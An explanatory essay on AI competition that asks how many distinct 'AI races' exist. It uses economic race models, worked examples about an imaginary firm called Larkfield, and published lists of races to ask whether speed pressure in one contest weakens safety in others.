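# How many AI races there are, and whether they share safety incentives

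## What a race is and what a safety incentive is

"The AI race" is the common name for the competition among companies and governments to build and use artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Politicians usually speak of it as a single contest. The Trump administration opened *America's AI Action Plan*, its July 2025 policy program, by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

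The Action Plan covers activities that have little in common. It compares the race to the space race and expects victory to bring new drugs, new materials, new forms of education and military advantage. It calls for America both to have the most powerful AI systems and to lead in applying them, which are different tasks. Sam Howell writes in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that the Biden administration had mostly trained people to build advanced models and run chip factories, whereas the new plan favors people who can put the models to use. A country could do well at building AI and badly at applying it, or the reverse. It is also not obvious that a company hurrying a drug-design program competes with a company hurrying a military one, or that skipping a test in the first program makes the second more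 dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many other products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit this definition. A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. California law defines the term more precisely. As the National Law Review summarizes it, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual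 work. There is no generally agreed definition, so people who speak of a race to AGI may have different goals in mind.

### What makes a competition a race

A race is a competition in which part of the reward depends on reaching a goal before a rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a slightly narrower definition, taken from the economics of patents, in which the first company gets the largest reward and each later company gets less than the one before it.

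With two companies the idea fits in one line. Let V1 be what a company earns if it finishes first and V2 what it earns if it finishes second. The prize is the difference, V1 − V2. A company whose chance of finishing first is p can expect to earn

V2 + p × (V1 − V2).

Working faster raises p, the chance of finishing first, but a higher p is worth something only if the prize is greater than zero. The prize is how much more first place is worth than second, which can be much less than the value of the technology. If a drug would earn $1 billion for the first company to sell it and $900 million for the second, the prize is $100 million. Read literally, Trump's remark means that V2, the value of finishing second, is close to zero.

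Whether there is a prize for coming first can differ from one field to the next. Askell and colleagues list the usual reasons to expect one: the first company can patent its invention or keep it secret, customers find switching tiresome, and an early leader can buy up scarce chips, data and talent. But they also list the advantages of coming second, such as learning from the leader's research and entering once the market and the rules are clearer, and they cite economists who think these often outweigh the advantages of coming first. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further and argue that AI competition has no finish line and is not a race at all.

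In ordinary competition, firms get no bonus for the order in which they finish. Two firms that sell similar accounting software compete on price and quality, and neither earns more this year because it launched first ten years ago. Such competition can be fierce without harming anyone but the firms. Askell and colleagues give the example of price wars, which mostly benefit customers. More competition also doesn't always make firms move faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) refers in its introduction to an "inverted-U" relation that economists have described, in which competition encourages innovation under some conditions and discourages it under others.

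An arms race is defined by how fast military budgets grow, whereas a race in the sense used here is defined by what the first to finish gains. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace described an arms race as two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign policies, raising their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) applied this definition to military AI and concluded that military AI did not meet it. One estimate put American defense spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget, though that figure is too old to settle the matter for 2026. Scharre allows that states may well be in a race to adopt AI across their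 economies without being in an arms race.

People also hurry when they have no competitors. A company without rivals still prefers income this year to income next year, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, counts this impatience, which economists call discounting, separately from the contest between companies. Deadlines have a similar effect. Scharre recounts the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, and the program manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre tells the story as a warning about what competition in military AI might do, but it involves no competitor, so a skipped test is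 not by itself evidence of a race.

### What safety costs a developer, and what it earns

Larkfield is an imaginary company that sells a chatbot to the public, holds a contract to supply AI to a defense ministry, and runs a unit that designs drugs. It is also training a frontier model, which it hopes to finish before its competitors finish theirs.

To make that model safer, Larkfield will need time and staff, and it will have to give up some things it could sell. While it runs tests, a rival can release first. The staff who select and check training data, study how people might misuse the model and do technical research on its reliability could otherwise be improving the product. Askell and colleagues give the examples of a company that caps the speed of its self-driving car and one that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it would threaten civil liberties. Larkfield might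 leave out a feature that lets the chatbot spend a customer's money without asking.

The other large expense is computing power, which a frontier developer divides among serving customers, researching more capable models and researching safety. In Gan's worked scenario, a developer at full speed gives half of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the remaining 45 percent to customers. If it raises the safety share to 20 percent, its knowledge of how to make models safe grows one and a half times as fast, since Gan assumes that half of that learning needs no dedicated chips and the other half grows only with the square root of the share. The developer loses sales if it takes the extra 15 percentage points from customers, and time if it takes them from capability research. By Gan's formula, taking them from capability research lengthens the passage from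 AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field from 18 months to about 20. Gan chose these values for illustration and did not measure them at any company. In this example, the developer can do much more safety research if it accepts a two-month delay, but that delay may be as long as its lead over competitors.

A safety shortcut is a test, safeguard or delay that a developer leaves out in order to move faster or sell more. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this very simply. Safe developers bear a cost c and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at a faster speed s > 1, but risk a disaster in which they lose what they have gained. The developer's motive is part of the definition, so a team that drops a test because it has found a better one has not taken a shortcut. Neither has a team that never realized the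 test was necessary, though the resulting accident could be just as bad. Askell and colleagues treat such ignorance as a separate problem, since a company that overestimates the safety of its own system will spend too little on safety even without a rival.

A developer's safety incentive is what it gains from a little more safety, minus what it loses in money, time or position by providing it. This incentive determines whether a shortcut tempts the developer. In an example with invented figures, Larkfield is considering one more month of tests on its frontier model. The tests would cost $20 million in staff and chips, and would save the company an expected $50 million in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. With no rival nearby, the safety incentive is $30 million and Larkfield runs the tests. Now suppose that a rival is close behind, the prize is $600 million, and a month's delay lowers Larkfield's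 chance of finishing first by ten percentage points. The delay costs a further $60 million in expectation. The safety incentive falls to minus $30 million, so a company that cares only about profit skips the tests, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

The calculation also leaves out people outside the company. If the extra month would spare them $200 million in expected harm, Larkfield would count none of it unless a court, a regulator or its own conscience made it do so. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an externality, such as the danger a faulty car poses to pedestrians. Gan uses the term hazard externality for the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. In Gan's model, the others include rival developers, because a catastrophe at one lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

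Companies can gain a great deal from reaching the market early and still have a strong safety incentive. Drug companies are in this position, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies pay for much of the harm that an unsafe drug does. In the terms of the example, outside rules have raised the $50 million above the cost of delay. They thought these forces were weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, much of the harm falls on third parties, and in 2019 few laws dealt with AI specifically. California and the European Union have since passed such laws, so the last reason is now somewhat weaker.

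Companies also have motives other than profit. Employees and founders may value safety for its own sake, and for them avoiding harm is a gain like any other. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers to study a bad case, but say they do not find this assumption plausible.

### Similar incentives, common causes and spillover

People who say that racing in one part of AI makes the rest less safe may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

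The weakest claim is that two races have similar incentives. Larkfield's chatbot team and its drug designers may both gain from being first, and both may be tempted to test less. Their incentives can be similar without being connected. In that case, a regulator who removed the temptation in drug design would not change the chatbot team's incentives.

A second possibility is that one outside cause acts on both races. Soon after taking office in 2025, Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that, according to Arbel and Tokson, had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. A change like that can make it easier to cut corners on safety in several fields at once. Investors who demand faster growth from every AI company could have the same effect. Safety would then decline in both the chatbot race and the military race, and an observer might easily conclude, mistakenly, that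 the decline in one had caused the decline in the other.

Spillover is a change in safety in one race caused by pressure or conduct in another. Suppose a competitor launches a better chatbot, and Larkfield's managers move half of the defense system's testers to the chatbot to get a new version out by spring. The defense system then reaches soldiers after fewer tests, even though no foreign army has fielded anything new and the ministry has not changed its deadline. Spillover can also improve safety. If the ministry insists on stricter tests, and Larkfield's engineers find and fix a fault in a model that the chatbot also uses, the chatbot becomes safer too.

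Distinguishing spillover from the other two claims requires asking what would happen if the pressure changed in one race while everything outside it stayed the same. A memo in which Larkfield's managers reassign the defense testers because of the rival chatbot would be much better evidence on this question than records showing that chatbots and military systems both received less testing in some year. All three claims predict such records, so the records can't show which claim is true.

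## How a race changes the choice between speed and safety

Whether pressure in one race can weaken safety in another depends first on how pressure affects behavior within a single race. Economists began to model this in the 1970s, for firms competing to patent an invention. Those models show when a rival gives a firm a reason to hurry or to ease off, but they don't include any danger. More recent models add the risk of a disaster.

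### Racing for a patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, described identical firms that each pay for research and then wait for a breakthrough, which comes at a random date. A firm that pays more can expect its breakthrough sooner. The first firm to succeed takes everything and the others get nothing. Let h be a firm's own chance of success per year, a the combined chance of its rivals, r the yearly rate at which the firm discounts later income, and V the value of the invention on the day the firm gets it. The firm's expected payoff is

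V × h / (r + a + h) − cost.

Loury counts V as a yearly income that never ends and divides it by r to get this single sum.

Suppose that V is 100, r is 0.05 and h is 0.2, so that the firm can expect its breakthrough after five years. Without a rival, its payoff before costs is 100 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 80. A rival with the same chance of success (a = 0.2) cuts this to 100 × 0.2 / 0.45, or about 44. The rival makes the whole project worth about half as much to the firm, but it makes extra speed worth more. The value of a small increase in h is

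V × (r + a) / (r + a + h)²,

which is 80 without the rival and about 123 with it. If the firm raises h from 0.20 to 0.21, it gains about 0.8 when it is alone and about 1.2 when it has a rival. A firm without rivals that works faster only gets the same prize a little earlier. A firm with a rival also wins some prizes that it would otherwise have lost.

Beyond some point, adding rivals lowers the value of speed. With four rivals of this kind (a = 0.8), the value of a small increase in h falls to about 77, less than with no rival. The firm is so unlikely to win that a little more speed seldom changes the result. In Loury's model, more rivalry makes a firm spend more only if h is at least a + r. That condition fails among identical firms in equilibrium, so each firm spends less as others enter. The first breakthrough still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it.

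*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), a reformulation of Loury's paper of the same title, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start, whereas Lee and Wilde's pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. With more rivals, the race ends sooner, so a firm has to sustain a high rate of spending for less time, and each firm spends more as rivals enter. Frontier developers have both kinds of cost, since they order data centers years ahead but pay for staff and electricity month by month. The number of competitors is therefore not enough to predict whether each will work faster.

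In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) surveyed the research on competition and innovation and concluded that economists have many models with clear predictions, but that it is hard to know which one suits a given market. The effect of competition depends largely on whether the winner can exclude rivals. If a patent excludes imitators, a firm in a competitive market usually has more reason to invest than a monopolist, because a monopolist's new product partly replaces its existing profits. If rivals can independently develop and use the same invention, competition usually weakens the reason to invest, because each firm can expect a smaller share of the market. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, because several labs have built models of similar ability through their own research.

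Loury's firms also decide only once how much to spend. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Christopher Harris and John Vickers, 1987) studies races with many steps, in which each competitor sees how far the other has come. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists this paper among studies of preemption, leapfrogging and "the discouragement of laggards". A laggard has more steps left to fund and a smaller chance of the prize, so it eases off, and the leader then faces less competition. If working faster also means taking fewer precautions, a close race should be more dangerous than a lopsided one.

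### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached that conclusion using a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

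A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his coauthors call enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The prize for winning in this model is therefore e, the difference in value between a team's own success and another team's.

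Suppose that both teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If the second team stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and that is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

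s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of about 0.5. Winning that way would give the second team an expected payoff of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for staying behind. The leader could choose full safety if its lead were twice as large, but would have to lower its safety level to 0.3 if the enmity doubled instead.

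In this equilibrium, the most capable team still wins, but it cuts its safety by 40 percentage points to stay ahead. It would also win if both teams took every precaution.

In this model, disaster usually becomes more likely when there are more teams or when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams at the highest enmity, whose capabilities may lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, because both take full precautions. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows nothing has little to gain from cutting precautions, because the cut will probably not change who wins, whereas a team that sees a rival just behind it knows that the cut matters. If there are five teams instead of two and none knows any team's capability, the probability of disaster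 rises from zero to 60 percent. However, adding teams makes disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

### Dividing an industry among more firms

Each new team in Armstrong's model brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models more firms sharing the same total resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

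In a simple model of the race, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals is certain to win, so working faster gains it nothing. If one of two equal firms works 1 percent faster, its chance of winning grows by about 0.5 percent. If one of ten equal firms does so, its chance grows by about 0.9 percent, because its rivals account for 90 percent of the total speed. Additional rivals don't make spending on safety more rewarding in the same way, because a firm's precautions make its own AGI safer, and the firm benefits from them only if it builds AGI first.

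Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find a critical market size, a number of firms above which AGI becomes so dangerous that a firm can expect to lose rather than gain by achieving it. Firms keep racing even then. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three, explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

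Here is an example with invented figures for Larkfield, the imaginary AI company. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 200 for every company. Otherwise, it would be worth 100 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others. If Larkfield builds it, the company can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a competitor builds it, Larkfield can expect −80. Larkfield would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather do so itself.

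Making the catastrophe worse does not change Larkfield's decision. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 200, Larkfield would expect −740 from building AGI and −800 from leaving it to the competitor, still a difference of 60. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a general result of this kind: when the same risk enters every player's payoff, it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy and so deters no one.

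The result depends on Larkfield being unable to change the danger. If AGI built by Larkfield had a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and AGI built by its competitor had a 40 percent chance, the danger would no longer cancel out and would give Larkfield another reason to race. Companies that consider themselves more careful than their rivals do reason this way. But if Larkfield could lower the danger by slowing down, a larger catastrophe would give it a stronger reason to slow down.

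The critical size also matters for policies that limit computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical size, because a firm can then put resources into both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous in a more crowded industry. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous where only a handful of firms compete.

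### When companies would rather slow down together

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety once, so no team can slow down on the condition that a rival does too, or respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows both, because its two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, which stands for things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the frontier, meaning the more advanced firm's capability, is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk per unit of time, called the hazard, may rise but never falls as the frontier moves further above the safety level.

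A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, meaning they advance at speed g along the safety level, their profits grow at the rate g × (α − β) and there is no danger.

To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is worth under the changing hazard that the firms really face. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of present profits, is

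1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing pays at least as well if the number under its fraction line is no larger than the number under racing's:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side of the last condition is the hazard the firms avoid when both slow down, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up.

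A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g) × α, because the rival's capability goes on cutting into its profits. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own behavior, and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
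- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In one case, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between these boundaries, so racing and pacing are both possible. Two firms that are level each get 1 / 2.5 = 0.40 times their present profits if both pace and 1 / 2.9 = 0.345 times if both race, so each would be about 16 percent better off if both pace than if both race.

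The firms may race anyway. Suppose one firm has a small lead and is deciding whether to slow down and let the other catch up. If it races, it gets 0.345 times its present profits. If it slows down and the other firm then paces alongside it, it gets about 0.370. If it slows down and the other firm keeps racing, it gets 0.340. Slowing down is better only if the leader expects the other firm to stop racing once it has caught up, and nothing in the equation implies that it will. In this middle region, joint pacing requires something that changes what each firm expects of the other, such as an agreement or a public commitment.

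Even under the pacing strategy, the leader keeps racing if capability is already far above the safety level, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Faster safety research favors pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Patience also favors pacing, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Growiec and Prettner (2025) as finding that people become less patient as the danger grows, which could undermine pacing.

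Pacing is also harder to keep up when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. During that lag, a firm can secretly build a lead by racing. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that joint pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time, in which the profits of two racing firms would grow by about 84 percent. With a longer lag, a firm does better by racing in secret than by pacing. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab and report on its unreleased models would shorten the lag.

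Armstrong and his coauthors found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes restraint easier. In Armstrong's model, teams can use this knowledge only to work out how much safety they can drop without losing, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to catch a rival that breaks its word. Frontier developers release models every few months and can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide as long as the firms are trying to pace themselves. If nobody expects restraint, learning that a rival is close may still lead a lab to cut its tests short.

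### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan separates three reasons the same firm may hurry: it is impatient, others would bear most of the harm, or it wants to beat a rival. The model follows three labs through the "takeoff period", when AI goes from automated engineering to superhuman science. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, so a month of delay can lower the total danger.

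Gan calls the reduction in danger that a lab demands before it accepts another month of delay its hurdle. For N labs, the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. For a race among three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 percent and π at one half, and fits κ at 7.5 percent a month. A lab with a one-year head start on a rival is then 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

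Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points to this hurdle. The hazard externality adds 0.50, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and so demands three times the reduction. The contest for the prize adds 7.5, bringing the total to about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that set one research share for all three labs, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent, because the danger to every lab would count and the labs as a group would gain nothing from the contest, since one of them gets the prize at any speed.

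The table shows what happens when Gan removes these forces from the model. The length for labs without the hazard externality follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all the danger they add, but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
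| Labs count a third of the danger they add, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent, if it comes first, but only 39 percent if the hazard externality has already been removed. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of the prize.

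These shares also depend on how dangerous AI is. The 75 percent probability for development at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25 percent. At 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20 percent if last, and 44 percent on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger force on average. Below about 11.8 percent, a contest is no longer needed to explain the labs' speed in the model, because discounting and the hazard externality would push them to put more than half of their computing power into research anyway. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The surveys cover AI development in general, and a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous, but the medians still leave the contest's large share far from certain.

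Gan's measure of the contest has another weakness. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The contest is whatever remains after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality. If labs invest heavily in research for some other reason, such as pressure from investors or the hope of selling a better product next year, the measure includes the effect of that reason in the contest.

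The omission of customer income matters most for the question of how many races there are. Gan's labs serve customers, but the income from those customers does not enter a lab's payoff. A lab that gained a hundred million chatbot users during the takeoff period would be no better off in the model. Gan left this income out to isolate the reward for developing faster. As a result, the model cannot show whether application races for chatbot users, military contracts or drug designs make frontier development more or less safe. The other models do not show this either. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits throughout, but from a single capability, and the rest of the models have a single goal that everyone is trying to reach.

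Gan's labs cannot choose to skip tests, either. The model fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing power, because a lab free to choose would shift the computing power that earns it nothing from customers into safety. In the model, the race is harmful because it leaves less time for safety research. When Gan raises the safety share to 25 percent at every lab, the labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

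One lab's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful and argue that competitors should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps without winning it, and by speeding up if the prize is relatively small.

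Gan's most surprising result is that an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, would slow labs to the pace of the common rule without any rule. All labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. If one of three labs does more research, it brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done so, and raises the shared danger by a third as much. Each lab therefore faces the same trade-off between danger and time as all three together. Actual releases are far from this ideal, because they come late, which gives the publishing lab a head start, and because labs keep some research to themselves. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The result does not cover the misuse of published models, because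 the catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI.

### What sets safety within one race

Taken together, the models point to five quantities that determine how much safety a developer gives up for speed.

- The prize. The larger it is, the more safety a developer will trade for a better chance of winning it. Enmity has the same effect as money.
- The number of rivals. More rivals usually make a race more dangerous, but each firm may work less hard in a crowded field, as in Loury's model.
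- The gap between competitors. A leader with a long lead can afford precautions that a leader with a short lead cannot, and a competitor far behind may ease off.
- The share of the hazard that the developer bears. A developer that would suffer all the harm it causes has a stronger safety incentive than one that would suffer a third of it. Even a developer that would suffer greatly may race if it believes that its rivals will cause the same disaster without it.
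- The visibility of rivals' progress. It helps firms that are trying to pace, because they can see whether others are keeping to the agreement, and it can hurt where firms use it only to judge how many precautions they can drop.

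## How many AI races there are

Each of the economic models above has one prize and one group of competitors. Companies and governments compete over many things that involve AI, so anyone applying these models has to decide which activities belong to the same race.

### Four tests for a single race

Two contests could count as one race for any of four reasons:

- Same prize. Success in either contest brings the winner the same reward.
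- Same rivals. The same companies or countries compete in both.
- Same scarce inputs. Both contests need chips, staff or money that competitors cannot easily get more of, so using more in one leaves less for the other.
- Carry-over. Winning one contest makes it easier to win the other.

The tests can give different results for the same two contests. Sprinters who enter both the 100 and the 200 meters at the Olympics face many of the same rivals and rely on the same legs, but they compete for separate medals, and winning the 100 gives them no head start in the 200.

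Chatbots and AGI are closely connected by most of these tests. The prizes differ, since chatbot companies compete for users and subscriptions, while the first company to build AGI might gain much more, or very little if others soon caught up. But the rivals are mostly the same. *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the main American competitors for AGI, and all five also offer chatbots. The chatbot market also has room for companies behind the frontier. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a cheap model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

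Both contests also need the same chips and people. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) cites an estimate that about a quarter of the demand for data center capacity in 2025 came from running finished models and the rest from training new ones, and that running models will account for more demand than training by 2030. It also cites estimates that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build and advance frontier models.

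Winning chatbot users helps a company in the frontier race by bringing in money and data. Developers have used up most public data, and Späth lists feedback from users of AI products among the most valuable sources left. A better model also wins customers, though Arbel and Tokson point out that customers care about cost, speed, style and reliability too. A company can attract the most use without having the most capable model. In a 2026 lecture at Stanford, Kahl showed the Chinese company DeepSeek ranked first by use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Kahl also cited a US government evaluation that put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones.

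Military drones have much less in common with AGI. Armies want drones that hit their targets. By Späth's count, more than 200 companies in Ukraine alone are involved in making AI-powered drones, whereas only a handful of companies are trying to build AGI. Drones need little from data centers once they are in the air, because they carry their own computers and use image recognition to reach the target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Späth concludes that states can acquire battlefield targeting and autonomous weapons without developing a frontier model. AGI might help its owner design better drones, but progress on drones would do little to help anyone build AGI.

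Some military AI, such as targeting software, needs the same data center chips as chatbots and frontier training, so military AI is itself more than one race. The Pentagon's Maven system, which helps planners choose targets, used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war with Iran. On its busiest days, it processed about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Späth equates with the use of about 80,000 heavy civilian users.

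Drug design and advertising have almost nothing in common. A drug company wants a patent on a medicine, and an advertising company wants a share of its customers' marketing budgets. They seldom compete, and a better way to place ads does not help anyone find a drug. Both may use data center chips, but their other needs differ. An advertiser needs an audience, while a drug company needs laboratories and factories because, as noted in Chivvis and Kahl's conversation, whoever invents a wonder drug still has to produce it.

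These three pairs involve five contests: chatbots, AGI, drones, drug design and advertising. The last column of the table shows how many races there are among the five if contests that pass a test together count as one.

| Test | Chatbots and AGI | Drones and AGI | Drug design and advertising | Number of races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prize | No | No | No | 5 |
| Same rivals | Mostly | No | No | 4 |
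| Same scarce inputs | Yes | No | Chips only | 2 |
| Carry-over | Yes | Only from AGI to drones | No | 4 or 1 |

The inputs test gives two races, because every contest except drones depends on data center chips. The carry-over test gives four if two contests count as one race only when each helps with the other. If help in one direction is enough, there may be only one race, because AGI could help its owner in all the other contests. Politicians who speak of a single race seem to have something like this in mind. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

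### Published counts

Several foreign policy writers have rejected the idea of a single race and offered their own lists. Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, has done so twice. He wrote the first list in 2025 with Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and they summarize it in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The second appeared in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). Jared Cohen, an executive at the bank Goldman Sachs, wrote about "multiple" races in *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, published in TIME magazine. The Brookings essay comes from a Washington think tank, and Späth works at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs.

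| Source | The races | Why they are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahl and Mitre, 2025 | AGI; AI in national security; AI in the economy; the world's AI infrastructure; a "race to the bottom" | The United States may lead in one and lose the others |
| *The Myth of the AI Race*, January 2026 | The best models; chips and data centers; technologies and standards used abroad; AI in machines and factories | An edge in one does not automatically carry over |
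| Cohen, February 2026 | Open and closed models; AGI and the spread of AI through society (no total given) | The United States and China have different priorities |
| Brookings, March 2026 | Efficiency, adoption and physical integration in China; AGI in the United States | Chip shortages and government policy push Chinese companies in other directions |
| Späth, July 2026 | The United States against China; all other states | Second place is a serious loss only for the two leaders |

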